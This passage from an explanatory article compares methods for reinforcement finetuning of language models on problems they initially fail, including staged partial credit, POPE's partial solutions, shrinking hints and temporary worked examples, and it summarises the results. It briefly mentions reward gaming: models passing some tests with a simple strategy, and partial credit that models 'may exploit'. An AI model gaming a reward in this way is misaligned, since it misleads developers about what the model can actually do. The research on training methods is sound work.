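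Training on the right kind of easier puzzles could replace partial credit. Sun and colleagues first trained the model on basic puzzles and then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. After training on puzzles about matching colour patterns, the model learned the target puzzles almost completely, but after training on puzzles that treated the colours as digits of a number, its performance stayed low. Because the model could learn simpler puzzles in the same notation, unfamiliar text was evidently not the only obstacle. It also had to learn how to build a factory that recognises a pattern.

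The staged reward failed on a harder family of puzzles, called PREPEND. The share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program. Presumably its programs passed some tests using a simple strategy that did not lead to a complete solution.

### Starting from part of a solution

Competition mathematics rarely offers such partial credit, but most problems come with a written solution. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used these solutions to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 problems that it had failed to solve in 128 attempts. Each attempt could use up to 32,000 tokens, so that few answers would be cut off.

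Researchers first tried to make the model explore more. An entropy bonus made its word choices increasingly random, and the model solved about as few hard problems as with ordinary training. Allowing larger increases in the probability of rare correct solutions had a similar effect. A correct solution can be thousands of tokens long, and one update strongly raises the probability of only some of them, often words such as "Wait" that introduce a change of approach. This makes the model less certain of its usual next word without teaching it the solution, and over many updates its outputs become close to random.

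Training for pass@k did not help either, and larger values of k gave worse results. To keep the model's attempts varied, the method gives wrong attempts some credit when another attempt in the group is right, which weakens the signal from a rare success. With the formula that Qu and colleagues used, each wrong attempt in a group of eight with one correct answer and k = 4 gets 43% as much credit as the correct one.

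POPE, short for privileged on-policy exploration, instead makes success easier to reach:

1. For each hard problem, the researchers cut the written solution at several evenly spaced points. They keep the shortest opening section from which the base model reaches the right answer at least once. If none works, they use a random section shorter than a quarter of the solution.
2. They add this section to the prompt, with an instruction to study it and complete the solution.
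3. They run GRPO on an equal mixture of prompts with and without the opening section. The model learns only from text that it writes itself and never practises copying the given section.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. HMMT is a difficult mathematics competition whose problems were not part of the training.

| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
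|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 29.1 |
| GRPO on the hard problems | 13.6 | 32.9 | 31.0 |
| POPE | 15.5 | 42.5 | 37.8 |
| SFT on the full written solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| GRPO on hard problems and 1,000 easier ones | 2.2 | 25.1 | 37.0 |
| POPE with the same 1,000 easier problems | 14.0 | 36.4 | 40.5 |

Ordinary GRPO made more progress than one might expect on problems chosen because the base model had failed 128 attempts at each. Some of those failures must have been bad luck, since the base model solved 0.6% of new attempts at the same problems. POPE improved pass@1 by only another 2 points but pass@16 by almost 10, so it mainly increased the number of problems the model could sometimes solve. These gains were measured on the training problems, and a reward for the final answer might teach the model to remember some answers. The improvement of almost 7 points on HMMT is better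 evidence that the model learned something general.

### How the help carries over

At test time, the model has to solve the problems without being given the opening section of a solution. Qu and colleagues explain why the training carries over by comparing a solution to a route. With part of the solution in the prompt, the model starts from a point where it can sometimes finish, and training makes it better at finishing from there. Without that help, it then only has to reach a similar point, rather than find the whole route.

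The model tends to go back over earlier steps, which appears to help. When it rechecks or restates the given section, it practises reasoning closer to the start of the problem. To test this, the researchers told the model not to repeat, paraphrase or refer to the given section. It then did better on prompts that contained the section but worse on the original problems, as their explanation predicts. However, the instruction also made the training prompts less like the test prompts, which could have had the same effect.

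SFT on the full solutions did much worse than POPE, and reinforcement finetuning after SFT solved hardly any more hard problems than reinforcement finetuning alone. On NarrativeQA, by contrast, SFT on 1% of the inputs was enough, probably because it only had to change the format. Written mathematics solutions are much terser than the model's own reasoning, and imitating them seems to have disrupted a way of reasoning that already worked fairly well.

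### Why easier problems hurt in one case and helped in others

Adding easier problems helped in the graph search, but in POPE, adding 1,000 of them to the training mixture lowered GRPO's success rate on the hard problems from 13.6% to 2.2%. Qu and colleagues attribute this to interference between problems. In a test with one hard and one easy problem, the model learned the hard one much more slowly when the easy one was unrelated than when it was closely related.

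Part of the drop may simply be due to the model practising less on hard problems, which made up only a fifth of the larger mixture. But that doesn't easily explain why performance on hard problems levelled off early even with equal numbers of easy and hard problems.

Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, found more transfer between mathematics problems. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems of mixed difficulty, including 147 that it had failed in all 64 initial attempts. On 22 separate problems that it had also failed 64 times, its accuracy rose from 0.6% to 23.9%. At the end of training, however, it still failed all eight attempts on more than three quarters of the 147 training problems.

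How much easier problems help therefore seems to depend on whether they require the same method as the hard ones. All the useful graphs required the model to follow and compare several branches, and the useful factory puzzles required it to match patterns. An easy mathematics problem may have little in common with a hard one, and a model may learn to solve the easy one in a way that doesn't help with the hard one.

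### Withdrawing the help gradually

Zhu and Han also measured how much help a model needs with problems it initially can't solve. They had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write step-by-step solutions to the 147 problems and showed Qwen3-1.7B different portions of these solutions.

| Share of the solution shown | None | 25% | 50% | 75% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success within eight attempts | 2.2% | 34.0% | 53.6% | 72.3% | 85.4% |

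The last figure isn't very informative, because a model that sees the whole solution can copy the answer. Showing the model only the first quarter of a solution is a better test, and it increased the success rate fifteenfold, enough for many groups to contain both right and wrong answers.

They then trained the model on 128 of these problems with a method that gradually removes solution steps from the prompt. Each problem has a limit on how many steps the prompt may contain, and each time the problem comes up, the prompt includes a random number of steps up to that limit. If at least half of the attempts succeed with fewer steps than the limit, the limit drops to that number, and it never rises. By the end of training, about 60% of the prompts contained no solution steps.

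The model succeeded in 31.8% of its attempts at the 22 separate problems, compared with 23.9% after GRPO on all 2,000. On 90 recent AIME problems, pass@256 reached 70.0%, compared with 60.0% for GRPO and 57.8% for the base model. SFT on the same 128 solutions again helped much less. Zhu and Han did not report a run of ordinary GRPO on the 128 problems without hints, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the hints. The model would probably have learned slowly in such a run, because almost every group would have failed at first.

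Other methods vary when the model gets help. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a method that shows the model part of the reference solution only after all its unaided attempts have failed, and uses an aided answer only if it is better than those attempts. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) tests both hints and progressively longer parts of the solution. It is hard to know in advance which problems need such help. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) notes that the reward stays at zero until the first success, so it is the same for a problem the model is about to solve and one it has no hope of solving.

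### Worked examples for unfamiliar tasks

All these methods need a solution to each problem they help with. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small collection of solved examples. At the start of training, half of the prompts, chosen at random, include two of these examples before the problem. This share falls steadily to zero by the end of training. Omitting the examples at random prevents the model from relying on them, and test prompts don't include them.

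On five kinds of generated puzzles, the method outperformed ordinary GRPO by 1.3 to 22.3 percentage points across Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The largest gain was in sorting words, where Qwen reached 76%, compared with 53% under ordinary GRPO. Ordinary GRPO also worked on most of these tasks, even from starting success rates of only a few percent, so the examples mostly improved training that was already effective.

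The more relevant experiment used Q, a terse programming language for financial databases. Q evaluates expressions from right to left and is rare in public code. The base model was a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen with extra pretraining on Q, and the collection contained 50 correct programs. The reward gave partial credit for each test passed and a large bonus for passing all of them.

| Model | Valid Q programs | Tests passed | Problems solved |
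|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Base model with examples in the prompt | 4.3% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| GRPO | 89.1% | 27.3% | 5.0% |
| GRPO with temporary examples | 80.9% | 43.0% | 26.3% |

Ordinary GRPO quickly taught the model to write valid programs but not to solve many problems. Kshirsagar's chess model had similarly learned to make legal moves without finding better ones. With temporary examples, the programming model wrote slightly fewer valid programs but solved five times as many problems.

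Agashe and colleagues attribute this to early successes that give the model something to learn from, and rewards were higher early in training. But examples in the prompt raised the base model's success rate only from 0.0% to 0.4%. On one of the puzzles, the examples lowered Qwen's initial success rate from 4.7% to 2.0%, but training with them gave a better final result. The examples may therefore also help by showing a useful approach that training can reinforce later, even if the first attempts to use it fail.

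The method can also make results worse. When Agashe and colleagues repeated the puzzle experiments with RLOO instead of GRPO, the method raised success by 26 to 47 points on three of the five puzzles but lowered it from 8.7% to 1.7% on matrix operations. On the one puzzle where they tested it, starting with examples in every prompt worked worse than using none.

### What each method needs and what it can repair

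All these methods use information that ordinary reinforcement finetuning doesn't have. The last column of the table is a judgement based on the results, since none of the studies distinguished between an unfamiliar format, a rarely used skill and missing knowledge.

| Method | Outside information | What it mainly repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Easier graphs (Prakash and Buvanesh) | Easier versions of the same task | Rarely used skill |
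| Partial credit, then full success (Sun and colleagues) | Tests that a partly correct program can pass | Rarely used skill |
| Related puzzles first (Sun and colleagues) | Easier tasks that need the same method | Rarely used skill |
| POPE (Qu and colleagues) | A written solution to each hard problem | Rarely used skill |
| Help that shrinks with success (Zhu and Han) | Step-by-step solutions from a stronger model | Rarely used skill |
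| Temporary worked examples (Agashe and colleagues) | 20 to 50 solved problems | Unfamiliar format and rarely used skill |

The choice of training method depends largely on what the developer has available. For a new programming language with a test suite, partial credit is easy to give, although models may exploit it. If the format is the only obstacle, writing solutions to every problem would waste effort. Training on easier versions of the task is a good option when a program can generate them, as it can for graph problems.

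None of these results shows that the methods can repair missing knowledge. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the prompt explained the new notation, and the Q model had already been trained on a lot of Q. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that the model lacks the necessary knowledge for some problems, and that giving it part of a solution may then not be enough. A partial solution can supply a fact for one problem, but the model must retain that fact and apply it when another problem requires it.

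Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems that it almost never solved. Solving a physics problem requires choosing the right principle and deciding which effects matter before doing any algebra. Yang tried five ways of supplying this setup during reinforcement finetuning. The model changed during training, but Yang could not show any improvement over ordinary reinforcement finetuning on new problems.

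Yang also examined 20 published models that had undergone reinforcement finetuning, two of them with hints. For these two, solving problems that the original model had failed in all eight attempts raised accuracy by at most 1.8 percentage points, after subtracting the problems that only the original could solve. This result is much less encouraging than POPE's gains on hard training problems, but the starting models had already learned from a stronger model's solutions, which left less to gain. Yang's own training run was small and could have missed a modest benefit, but it provided no evidence that hints during reinforcement finetuning can replace the training text that a model lacks.
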